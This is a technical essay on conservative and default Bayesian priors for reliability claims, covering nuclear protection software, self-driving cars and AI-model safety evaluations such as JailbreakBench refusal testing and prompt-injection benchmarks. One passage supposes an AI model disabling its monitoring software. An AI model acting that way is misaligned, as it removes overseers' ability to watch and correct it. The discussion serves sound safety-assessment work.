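Conservative Bayesian inference reports only the unfavourable end of the range. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011) for software in safety systems, where experts struggle to state even one or two points of a prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues proved a version for threshold claims in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor states only a confidence c that the failure rate is at most e, which might be the developers' design goal. Zhao and colleagues argue that a complete prior would add assumptions the assessor can't justify.

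We can find the lowest possible probability that the failure rate p is below t, where t > e, by placing each of the two parts of the prior where it supports that claim least. The likelihood of a clean test, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises.

The first part, c, can lie anywhere from 0 to e. A clean test is least likely at e, so the claim gets the least support if all of c sits there. The second part, 1 − c, lies somewhere above e. Whatever falls between e and t would support the claim, so the least favourable prior puts all of it above t. It sits just above t, because among the rates that contradict the claim, that is where a clean test is most likely. The posterior probability of the claim is therefore at least

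c(1 − e)^n / [c(1 − e)^n + (1 − c)(1 − t)^n]

In the running example, t is 1% and n is 200. If the goal e is 0.1%, the two powers are 0.819 and 0.134.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Lowest probability of "below 1%" after 200 clean trials | Clean trials needed to guarantee 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 569 |
| 50% | 86% | 326 |
| 90% | 98% | 83 |

The 200 clean trials multiply the odds by about 6.1, so an assessor needs to start about 76% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% to accept the claim that it is below 1%. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs fewer trials than the 191 required under the Jeffreys prior, so a worst case over a class of priors can be more favourable than a default prior. This happens because the Jeffreys prior gives rates of at most 0.1% a probability of only 2%. If an assessor keeps only that number and discards the rest of the prior's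 shape, the guaranteed probability that the rate is below 1% drops from 95.5% to 11%. Most of the support for the claim under the Jeffreys prior therefore comes from how it spreads probability over the remaining rates, which few assessors could defend in detail.

No number of clean trials can support a threshold lower than e. The assessor has not specified how the confidence c is distributed over rates up to e, so all of it might sit at e, above the threshold.

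The least favourable prior also changes with the question. For an assessor with 50% confidence, the highest possible forecast is about 239 failures in 100,000 uses, and it comes from a prior that puts half its probability at a failure rate of 0.1% and half at about 0.73%. Both rates are below 1%, so anyone who reused this prior for the threshold claim would give the claim a probability of 100%, when only 86% is guaranteed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn against this error in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, pointing out that no single prior is the worst case for every question.

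### Nuclear protection and self-driving cars

Bishop and colleagues developed the method with the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in mind. The plant's software-based protection system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than one in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the plant's safety case then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence that the system met the stricter figure made it safe to assume that it met the looser one.

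Bishop and colleagues checked whether such reasoning can be sound by calculating the highest expected failure probability consistent with one stated belief. Before any testing, an expert who wants to use one in 1,000 as a conservative figure must be 99.91% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, because if that belief is wrong, the system might always fail. An expert who is 99% confident of a rate below 0.05% must start with a figure of 1.05%, but just 50 failure-free demands lower it to 0.057%. With further failure-free demands, it approaches 0.05% but never goes below it.

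To assess self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues used the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, as the threshold. They supposed that a manufacturer aimed for a rate 100 times lower. A standard calculation without a prior requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the manufacturer has met its goal needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. An assessor who is 50% confident needs 273 million, almost the same as in the calculation without a prior.

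The conservative method requires many more miles when the record includes failures. Zhao and colleagues considered a record with 43 fatalities and a claim that the fatality rate is below 0.872 per 100 million miles. Supporting that claim requires 6.40 billion miles with the uniform prior and 6.33 billion with the Jeffreys prior, so the choice between them hardly matters with this many failures. The conservative method, with 90% prior confidence, requires 78.9 billion miles.

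This figure also depends on an assumed lower limit on the failure rate. Without one, the least favourable prior could put all the favourable probability at a rate of zero, where fatalities are impossible, so a single fatality would reduce the confidence to zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 10^−15 per mile, to allow for events such as a burst tyre. If the minimum were 10^−12, the required distance would fall to about 45 billion miles. The lower limit can therefore affect the conclusion after a failure, although it has no effect on a threshold claim after a test without failures.

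They also asked how far a clean record carries over to an updated vehicle. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version and only the comparison connects it to the new one. Past a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the number of miles the new one needs. Such a record may mean that the old version was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

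### Priors that allow a rate of exactly zero

As Haldane did, some software assessors reserve some prior probability for a failure rate of exactly zero, to allow for the possibility that a program has no relevant faults and will never fail. For example, an assessor might put half the prior probability at zero and spread the rest uniformly.

| After 200 clean trials | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Half at zero, half uniform |
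|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the uniform prior's posterior | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 |
| Probability of a rate below 1% | 86.7% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a million further uses without failure | 0.02% | 1.4% | 99.5% |

The posteriors in the first and last columns are only about 0.005 apart, yet a million uses without a failure are almost impossible under one and almost certain under the other. The distance is infinite on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It would be infinite for any mass at zero, however small, so it can't show whether that mass is large enough to determine the forecast or is negligible.

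The 99.5% comes mostly from the uniform half of the prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the caution of this kind of prior deceptive. The uniform half implies that a program with faults fails half the time on average. That looks pessimistic, but a program that bad would almost certainly fail within 200 trials, so 200 trials without a failure raise the probability of a zero rate from 50% to 99.5%.

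Strigini and Povyakalo instead keep the mass at zero and choose the rest of the prior to make future failure-free operation as unlikely as possible. For a million further uses, the worst choice puts the other half of the prior probability at a failure rate of about one in 100,000. Two hundred clean trials provide little evidence against that rate, but a million uses would almost certainly produce a failure. The guaranteed chance of a million clean uses is therefore just over 50%, barely higher than before the test. For the next 200 uses, it is 83%. The threshold claim has a different worst case, and the earlier formula with e set to zero gives it a guaranteed probability of 88%. So an assessor who gives even odds that the system can never fail still can't accept "below 1%" without knowing more about the other half of the prior.

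The argument for a mass at zero is strongest for small programs. A program fails only on inputs that it handles wrongly, so if there are none, its failure rate is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an expert might reasonably believe the designers of a simple, formally verified system "got it completely right". They think this would be easier for experts to defend than the claim that a system is too complex to be correct but has an extremely low failure rate. A 99% probability that a program has no faults also gives at least 99% confidence that it will survive any number of demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calculate that a program with faults would need a failure probability of about one in 10,000 per demand to have a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, and about one in a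 million to have the same chance of surviving 10,000.

Evidence for placing some prior probability on perfection, meaning a failure rate of zero, might include proofs, inspections, and the same team's record with earlier products. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues base their claims on the operating experience of similar systems. Such experience is never conclusive, since a product that has run for years without failing may still contain a fault, but a single failure of the system under test disproves perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers do abandon the argument that a product is faultless once it fails.

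The argument is much weaker for a language model. It usually draws each word or part of a word at random from a probability distribution that gives every option some chance, so a dangerous reply may be extremely unlikely but is not impossible. If developers exclude the unlikely options or always select the most likely one, the rate can be zero, but only if no input in the stated distribution leads to a dangerous reply. Developers would have to prove this for a system with no precise specification of correct behaviour. A large model resembles Bishop and colleagues' second case, the system too complex to be correct.

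However, the failure rate may be that of a larger system that includes the model. If the failure is disabling monitoring software, a simple access control outside the model might make it impossible, and engineers can verify that control by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument for cars, where an assessor can justify more prior confidence in a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop than in the machine-learning software it protects. With such a control, the assessor has to defend the prior mass at zero with evidence about the control.

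An assessor can also move the mass from zero to a very low positive failure rate, which Strigini and Povyakalo call "quasi-fault-freeness". If half the prior is at one in a billion and the rest is uniform, the chance of a million clean uses after the test is 99.4%. For a billion uses it falls to 37%, whereas with the mass at zero it would be 99.5%. An assessor who can't tell these two priors apart has no basis for a forecast over a billion uses.

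### How many clean trials support a forecast of no failures?

Salako and Muhammad generalise these worst cases to priors where the assessor can state the probabilities of several ranges of failure rates. They ask how likely the system is to handle the next m demands without failure. With the uniform prior, after 4,602 demands without failure, the chance of no failure is 99% over the next 46 demands, 90% over the next 500 and 82% over the next 1,000.

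They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, from there up to a second cut-off, and above that cut-off. They tried second cut-offs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. To guarantee the same chances of survival, the system needed between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands, roughly ten times as many as with the full uniform prior. The uniform prior's shape within those ranges had therefore reduced the number of tests needed by more than 30,000.

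Failures reduce this extra testing requirement but do not remove it. For 46 future demands and the highest cut-off, the requirement after nine failures is about 46,000 demands with the uniform prior and 245,000 in the worst case, about five times as many. But ten failures are enough to bring the forecasts from the uniform and Jeffreys priors within 4% of each other. Agreement between those two priors after several failures is therefore not evidence that every prior with similar broad features would agree.

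With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, no matter how many successes there are. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative. They argue that it reflects how little the assessor has committed to, and that the remedy is evidence that the failure rate is very low but not zero.

### Doubt about independent trials

All of these guarantees assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this too. Besides the failure rate, their model has another unknown, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. The trials are independent if this probability equals the failure rate, and failures and successes come in clusters if it is higher.

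They applied the model to a nuclear protection system with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor gave a 5% probability to clustering and another 5% to the opposite pattern, in which failures and successes alternate more often than by chance. At first, the guaranteed confidence in the target stayed close to its value under independence. As clean tests accumulated, it rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. The doubt about alternation had no visible effect, so the doubt about clustering caused the decline.

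A simplified version of the running example shows why. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 0.1% with independent trials, 5% to a rate just above 1% with independent trials, and 5% to a rate just above 1% with trials that all succeed or fail together. In the last case the whole test amounts to one trial, so it has a 99% chance of being clean however long it runs. After 200 clean trials, the probability that the rate is below 1% is 93%, compared with 98% if the assessor had no doubt about independence. That 93% is about the maximum, so more trials of the same kind can't bring this assessor to 95%. After 1,000 clean trials the probability falls to 87%, because even a model with a 0.1% failure rate would be expected to fail about once in that many independent trials, so the clean record is evidence that the trials succeed or fail together.

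The decline depends on the good model having a positive failure rate. If its rate were exactly zero, we would expect a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which some prior confidence that the software is fault-free brings the conservative answer much closer to the one under independence.

### Are worst-case priors too implausible to matter?

One objection is that nobody holds these priors. The least favourable prior in the running example allows only two failure rates, 0.1% and a value just above 1%, and the second was chosen to match the claim. Raising the threshold to 2% would change the prior without changing anyone's beliefs about the model.

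Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and that the two-point prior only marks the limit of what follows from them. Requiring a smooth prior would barely change that limit, since two narrow peaks around the same rates give almost the same answer. The conservative result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one only as the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower ranges of failure rates. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* adds that very conservative results can serve as a warning to regulators who face claims based on less rigorous reasoning.

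This reply justifies using the bound as a check, but an assessor who holds further beliefs should use them. Bishop and colleagues concede that their worst case is too conservative to represent a real expert, who would not rule out every rate below the stated goal. In the running example, the assessor gives a 50% probability to a rate of at most 0.1%. Adding a 90% probability that the rate is at most 1% raises the guaranteed probability of the claim from 86% to 97%. The verdict then depends on the second belief, which the assessor has to defend separately.

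Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues propose removing unreasonable priors from the class before seeing the data. In one example, the assessor gives perfection a probability of 50% and a failure rate above 0.1% a probability of 1%. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the guaranteed probability of perfection rises only to 50.5%, because the test can't distinguish a perfect program from one with a tiny failure rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that an assessor would rarely put a lump of probability on any particular rate other than zero, so they exclude priors with such lumps and, for illustration, describe the positive rates with a beta distribution. This hardly changes the result. The guaranteed probability rises to 96% only when they also exclude beta distributions whose density becomes infinite at 0 or 1.

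Nearly all of the gain comes from that last exclusion, which also rules out the shape of the Jeffreys prior. An assessor who considers the Jeffreys prior reasonable can't accept the exclusion, so can't claim the 96%.

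## How much do priors matter in current Bayesian evaluations of AI models?

Priors matter little when a model both succeeds and fails often, but they can determine the result when nearly every trial ends the same way. If a model answers 15 of 20 questions correctly, its estimated accuracy is 72.7% under the uniform prior and 73.8% under the Jeffreys prior. The difference is small compared with a 95% interval about 36 percentage points wide. But if an assessor in a safety test runs each of 100 dangerous prompts five times and sees no failures, a common method puts the average failure rate at 8% under the Jeffreys prior and 14% under the uniform prior.

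Many evaluations use no prior because they report no uncertainty. *HiBayES*, a 2025 paper by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute on a statistical framework for AI evaluations, notes that most evaluation reports give only point estimates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a frequentist approach, although it counts one of its recommendations as evidence for Bayesian methods.

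### Uniform priors for small tests

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior for small benchmarks and support this advice with simulations. They drew 100 true success rates from the uniform prior and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

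With 100 questions, the usual interval based on the standard error covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian interval came close to its target coverage at every sample size, and so did the Wilson interval, a frequentist formula that doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero.

The Bayesian result had to come out this way because, for any dataset, the true rate has a 95% posterior probability of lying inside the interval. If the true rates come from the prior used in the analysis, coverage averaged over all datasets must therefore be 95%. The simulation shows how far the usual interval falls short of that coverage, but it can't show whether the uniform prior suits a particular model.

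In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from other distributions: Beta(10,10), centred on 50%, Beta(100,20), centred on 83%, and Beta(20,100), centred on 17%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly with more data. They also fixed the success rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each, and found much the same behaviour.

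None of these checks focuses on rare failures. A 95% success rate is a 5% failure rate, and Beta(20,100) almost never produces a rate below 5%. In the main simulation, only about one of the 100 uniformly drawn rates would be below 1%, so even very poor coverage at such rates would barely change the average. The next table gives the exact coverage of 95% intervals at three low failure rates for a test with 100 trials.

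| True failure rate | Standard-error interval | Wilson interval | Uniform-prior interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The last column is zero because the uniform-prior interval after 100 trials always starts above the true rate of 0.01%. A two-sided interval cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, so after 100 clean trials it runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, and any failures raise the lower end further. After a clean test, the narrowest interval with 95% probability, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a common alternative, avoids the problem because it starts at zero.

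A claim that the failure rate is below some threshold needs only an upper bound, and the uniform prior does well there. With 200 trials, its 95% upper credible bound is never below 1.48%, so it always exceeds true rates lower than that. When the true rate is just above 1.48%, the bound still exceeds it in 94.9% of tests. The Jeffreys bound can be as low as 0.95%, and when the true rate is just above that, the bound exceeds it in about 85% of tests. If the true rate is 1%, an assessor using the Jeffreys prior will wrongly accept the claim "below 1%" in 13% of 200-trial tests, while one using the uniform prior will never accept it.

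This is a good argument for the uniform prior in the running example, but Bowyer and colleagues give a different one. They choose uniform priors so that error bars "are determined only by the benchmark results". No prior achieves that after a clean test, since even switching from one default prior to another changes the verdict. Luettgau and colleagues take the opposite view, that it is often unreasonable to treat all performance levels as equally likely. An evaluator usually knows something about how hard the test is and about earlier models from the same developer.

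### One prior for each prompt

The calculations so far give every trial the same failure rate, but a model may refuse one dangerous request every time and comply with another half the time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each prompt repeatedly and gives each its own failure rate, with a separate beta prior. The results for one prompt don't affect the estimate for another.

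The separate posteriors are used to calculate three summaries: the average rate, the worst prompt's rate, and the number of prompts whose rate of desired behaviour exceeds a threshold. The distribution of the third can be calculated exactly. The other two are estimated by drawing 10,000 random values from each prompt's posterior and combining them.

One of their four case studies tests GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that the model should refuse. They chose the Jeffreys prior because they weakly expected the model to refuse each request either almost always or almost never. For MT-Bench, in which a judge compares two models' answers, they used the uniform prior because they knew little about which model the judge would prefer.

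Some of the JailbreakBench findings clearly come from the data. Kher and colleagues estimate a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. The prior has little influence on this finding because the estimate rests on many observed failures. A developer who ran each request only once could learn that some requests get through, but not that an attacker could repeat one of them and succeed almost every time.

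The estimated number of reliably refused requests depends much more on the prior when there are only a few runs. In an appendix, Kher and colleagues repeated their analysis with five priors, from Beta(1,1) to Beta(0.1,0.1). For each prior, they measured the average error, meaning how far the estimated number of prompts above the threshold was from the number calculated directly from all the stored runs. The table shows the difference between the largest and smallest average errors across the five priors. "Even" means every prompt received the same number of runs, and "adaptive" means an algorithm chose the prompt expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

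| Benchmark | Prompts | 2 runs per prompt, even | 2 runs, adaptive | 5 runs per prompt, even | 5 runs, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 27 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 60.4 | 70.0 |

On JailbreakBench, the choice of prior changes the error by 60 to 70 prompts out of 100. Kher and colleagues explain that after so few runs the estimates are still far below the reference count of 95, so each prior's error depends on how close to 95 it starts. They conclude that adaptive testing doesn't systematically increase dependence on the prior. That is a fair comparison of the two ways of allocating runs, but the estimates on this safety benchmark are highly sensitive to the prior under both.

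A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose the model refuses all 100 requests on every run. The next table shows the expected number of requests with a failure rate below 5%.

| Prior for each request | Before any runs | After 2 clean runs of each | After 5 clean runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 5 | 14 | 26 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 14 | 37 | 54 |
| Beta(0.1,0.1) | 38 | 82 | 89 |

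The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 67 requests after two runs and 63 after five. Kher and colleagues found similar gaps of 65 and 60 with even allocation, so most of the sensitivity to the prior probably comes from requests that the model always refused. Five clean runs of a request can't establish that its failure rate is below 5%. With the uniform prior, it takes 58 clean runs to reach a 95% posterior probability that the rate is that low.

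Adaptive testing adds a further problem on JailbreakBench because the algorithm repeatedly tests requests that the model seems to refuse, to confirm that the refusal rate exceeds 95%. After an average of two runs per request, it had tested only 51% of the requests, and the estimates for the rest came entirely from the prior. It had tested all 100 requests after an average of four runs per request. At the 95% threshold, adaptive testing saved no runs compared with dividing runs evenly among requests, although it saved 54% to 84% at thresholds of 80% or lower.

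The worst-prompt summary can also be misleading when the model never fails a test. If all 100 requests have five runs without a failure, the median estimate of the highest failure rate among them is about 50% under the Jeffreys prior and 56% under the uniform prior. Both priors therefore imply a dangerous weakness somewhere in the set. This happens because each posterior leaves a small probability of a high failure rate, and with 100 independent posteriors, at least one high rate becomes likely.

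### How vague priors add up to a strong one

The problem is clearest in the average failure rate. After five clean runs, the uniform prior gives each prompt a posterior of Beta(1,6), with a mean of 1/7, or 14.3%. The Jeffreys prior gives Beta(1/2,11/2), with a mean of 8.3%. Averaging over 100 prompts leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of a single prompt's.

| Analysis of 500 clean runs | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | Wasserstein-1 distance |
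|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prior for each of 100 prompts | 8.3%, standard deviation 1.0 points | 14.3%, standard deviation 1.2 points | 6.0 points |
| One shared failure rate | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.10 points |

Here the Wasserstein distance does show the effect of the prior. With separate priors, it is 60 times as large as with one shared rate and about five times the standard deviation of either posterior, so the two posteriors barely overlap. The probability that the average failure rate is below 12% is more than 99% under the Jeffreys prior and about 3% under the uniform prior.

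A uniform prior adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data for each prompt. This is very little information about one prompt, but across 100 prompts it adds up to 100 imaginary failures in 200 imaginary trials. Including the 500 real runs, none of which failed, gives 100 failures in 700 trials, or 14.3%. Jeffreys priors add 50 imaginary failures in 100 imaginary trials, which gives 50 in 600, or 8.3%.

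The combined prior is also strong before any testing. Each uniform prior allows any failure rate from 0% to 100%, but averaging 100 independent rates largely cancels out the high and low values. The resulting prior for the average is centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. The prior probability that the average is below 1% is 1 divided by 100 factorial, or about 10^−158. An assessor who chooses uniform priors to express ignorance about each prompt is therefore assuming with near-certainty that the model fails about half the time overall.

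Adding more prompts makes this worse because it narrows the uncertainty without lowering the estimate. With 1,000 prompts and five clean runs of each, the uniform priors still give an average failure rate of 14.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Only more runs per prompt lower the estimate. It reaches 1% after 98 clean runs of each prompt with the uniform prior, or 49 with the Jeffreys prior.

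For an assessor who wants to know whether the average failure rate is below 1%, comparing the two default priors would not show how much the answer depends on the prior. Both give that claim a probability of less than 10^−28 when each prompt has a separate prior, and more than 99% when all prompts share one failure rate. The verdict depends on whether the prompts' rates are assumed to be independent. That assumption is also part of the prior, so a check that changes only the shape of each beta distribution leaves out the most important part.

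The same approach can work well for ranking models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also gives each question its own prior, using the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two possible outcomes. With uniform priors, binary outcomes and n runs of each question, the estimated average is (n × observed average + 1)/(n + 2). This pulls every model's score towards 50% but keeps the models in the same order. The pull matters much more when estimating a rare failure rate, because after one clean run per prompt the formula gives an average failure rate of one-third.

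Treating all 500 runs as independent trials with one shared failure rate can err in the other direction. Suppose the 100 prompts are a random sample from a large collection in which 2% of prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do. Running each prompt five times then adds no information, because its result never changes. The test has a 13% chance of showing no failures, which is the chance that the sample contains no prompts that cause them. An analysis that treats the runs as independent, each with the average failure rate of 2%, would put that chance at 0.004%.

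### Sharing information between prompts

Hierarchical models use partial pooling, a compromise between estimating separate failure rates and estimating one shared rate. Each prompt or group of prompts has its own rate, but these rates come from a common distribution whose centre and spread are also unknown. Results from every group help to estimate that distribution, which pulls each group's estimate towards the centre. The pull is stronger for groups with few trials and when the groups seem similar.

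For the 100 prompts with five clean runs each, partial pooling removes the implausible averages of 8% and 14%. If the prompts' failure rates follow a common beta distribution whose mean has a uniform prior, the estimate of that mean ranges from 0.2%, when all prompts have the same failure rate and the runs count as 500 independent trials, to 1%, when the rates differ as much as possible and the runs count as only 100. Where the estimate falls in this fivefold range depends on how much the prompts differ, and a clean test contains very little information about that.

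Bowyer and colleagues use this kind of model for questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. Each cluster's rate follows Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is the overall rate and d controls how similar the clusters are. The correlation between two results in the same cluster is 1/(d + 1), so they nearly always agree when d is small. Bowyer and colleagues give d a gamma prior with a mean of 1. In their simulations, only the Bayesian interval from the clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size.

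Suppose the 200 clean trials in the running example come from 20 prompt templates with 10 prompts each. The table shows how the probability that the overall failure rate is below 1% depends on d.

| Value of d | Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent trials | "Below 1%", uniform prior on θ | "Below 1%", Jeffreys prior on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 0 | 200 | 87% | 95% |
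| 10 | 0.09 | 144 | 77% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 59 | 45% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 25 | 23% | 52% |

Even a correlation of 0.09 reverses the conclusion reached with the Jeffreys prior. Over the whole table, changing d moves the claim's probability by as much as 64 percentage points, while switching between the two priors on θ moves it by at most 29. The hierarchical model is still sensitive to the choice of prior, but now mostly to the prior on how much groups vary.

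More clean results from the same templates can't determine the value of d. With a uniform prior on θ, the clean record is about 5.5 times as likely if d is 0.1 as if it is 10. The same effect limited the assessor in Salako and Zhao's model of dependent tests. A test with both successes and failures can show how strongly results cluster. For example, Luettgau and colleagues found that on most GAIA tasks, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

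They also used a beta distribution for each task's success rate when modeling the GAIA results, but gave the parameter corresponding to d a gamma prior with a mean of 10 instead of 1. The two priors are not directly comparable because the GAIA model has other terms for differences between tasks. Still, each prior is a sensible choice for its own example, and the table shows how much the results can depend on such a choice after a clean test.

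HiBayES usually works on the log-odds scale. In its simplest example, Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The prior for the overall log-odds is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus a second normal term whose size is uncertain. They call these priors mildly informative. With so many questions and success rates of 47% and 84%, the prior hardly affects the results.

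The same prior would have a large effect on a test for rare failures. After 200 trials without a failure in a single domain, it gives a probability of about 53% that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with 87% under the uniform prior. Without the second normal term, that probability falls to 10% and the expected failure rate rises to 2%. The Wasserstein distance between that posterior and the uniform prior's posterior is 1.5 percentage points, six times the distance between the uniform and Jeffreys posteriors. A normal distribution on the log-odds makes rates near zero very unlikely, so the small change to its spread has a large effect on estimates near zero.

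Other work supports hierarchical models for their intended purposes. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that ignoring grouping gives biased estimates. In its agent tests, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that well-specified models of a related kind estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but rely on more assumptions.

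A hierarchical model also requires related prompts to be grouped. *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) groups them by their embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. The paper tests language models' vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Accounting for variation in a model's output between runs sometimes made the findings less definite.

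Llewellyn and Gray report in a later version of *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that their model reduced average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to attack. Embeddings are especially useful when failures are rare, because they can suggest which prompts are alike even if the AI model being tested never fails. But similar wording can't show how strongly failures would be correlated, so the prior still has to supply that correlation.

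### How evaluators check their priors

Published checks mostly test whether a method works well on average rather than whether a single result would hold under a different prior. Bowyer and colleagues vary the distribution that generates the true rates but always analyse the data with the uniform prior, so their results show how the method performs when its prior is wrong. An evaluator who has run one test and seen no failures would also need to know what they would have concluded with a different prior.

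Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior before looking at the data and judges whether they are plausible. This would reveal the problem with the log-odds prior above, which assigns a probability of only about one in 8,000 to a failure rate below 1%. It would also reveal the problem with the 100 separate uniform priors, because nearly every simulated model would fail about half the time. Neither problem is obvious from the prior for a single parameter.

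Each worked example in HiBayES uses one set of priors. Luettgau and colleagues compare statistical models by how well they are expected to predict new data, but do not compare the conclusions from different priors. Llewellyn and Gray report improvements in accuracy and predictive fit, which also do not show how much any one conclusion depends on the prior.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes prior sensitivity in its result by replacing a single prior with a set of priors and reporting the range of posterior conclusions. Its model treats broad domains such as coding and law as independent, on the grounds that they require different abilities, and treats the subdomains within each as related. The range covers only the priors in the set, so an assessor still has to defend the choice of set and the assumption that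 the domains are independent.

Kher and colleagues come closest to a direct check by rerunning the same analysis with five priors. But they report the spread in error relative to a reference count, which they could calculate only because they had stored at least 100 runs of each JailbreakBench request. An assessor with five runs per request would not have that reference count.

Neither Kher and colleagues, Bowyer and colleagues, nor the HiBayES examples measure a distance between posteriors from different priors. Such a distance would be easy to calculate for the number of reliably refused requests, and it needs no reference count. After five clean runs of each of the 100 requests, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the uniform and Jeffreys posteriors for that number is 27 requests.

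## What evidence makes the choice of prior matter less?

A longer test with no failures can lead to the same conclusion under two different priors about whether the failure rate is below a threshold t. But the number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/t, which makes this impractical for very low thresholds. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make rare failures common enough to count, or to forecast them from near misses. These estimates need no prior on the failure rate, but they rest on other assumptions that may be wrong.

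### Planning for the stricter prior

An assessor can choose the test's length in advance so that a result with no failures will meet the standard under both default priors. The table shows how many failure-free trials are needed for a 95% standard.

| Claim | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 191 | 298 |
| Below 0.1% | 1,920 | 2,994 |
| Below 0.01% | 19,207 | 29,955 |

In the running example, 298 trials without a failure, instead of 200, would settle the disagreement. At every threshold, the uniform prior requires about 56% more trials than the Jeffreys prior, and under either prior, a threshold ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials to illustrate the limit of what an evaluator could run. If none of those trials failed, the evaluator could claim a failure rate below one in 33,000 under the uniform prior and below one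 in 52,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

Some assessors need more clean trials than are needed under the uniform prior. An assessor who assumes only a 50% chance that the failure rate is at most 0.1% needs 326.

The model also has to complete the test without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of doing so in 298 trials, and one with a rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance, although both rates are below 1%. To reject fewer such models, the assessor can decide in advance to extend the test to 472 trials if exactly one failure appears in the first 298. One failure in 472 trials is enough to accept the claim under the uniform prior. The extension raises the 0.1% model's chance of passing from 74% to 93%. It also raises the chance of passing a model whose true rate is 1% from 5.0% to 7.6%, so a regulator who wants to limit wrongful acceptances has to account for that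 increase.

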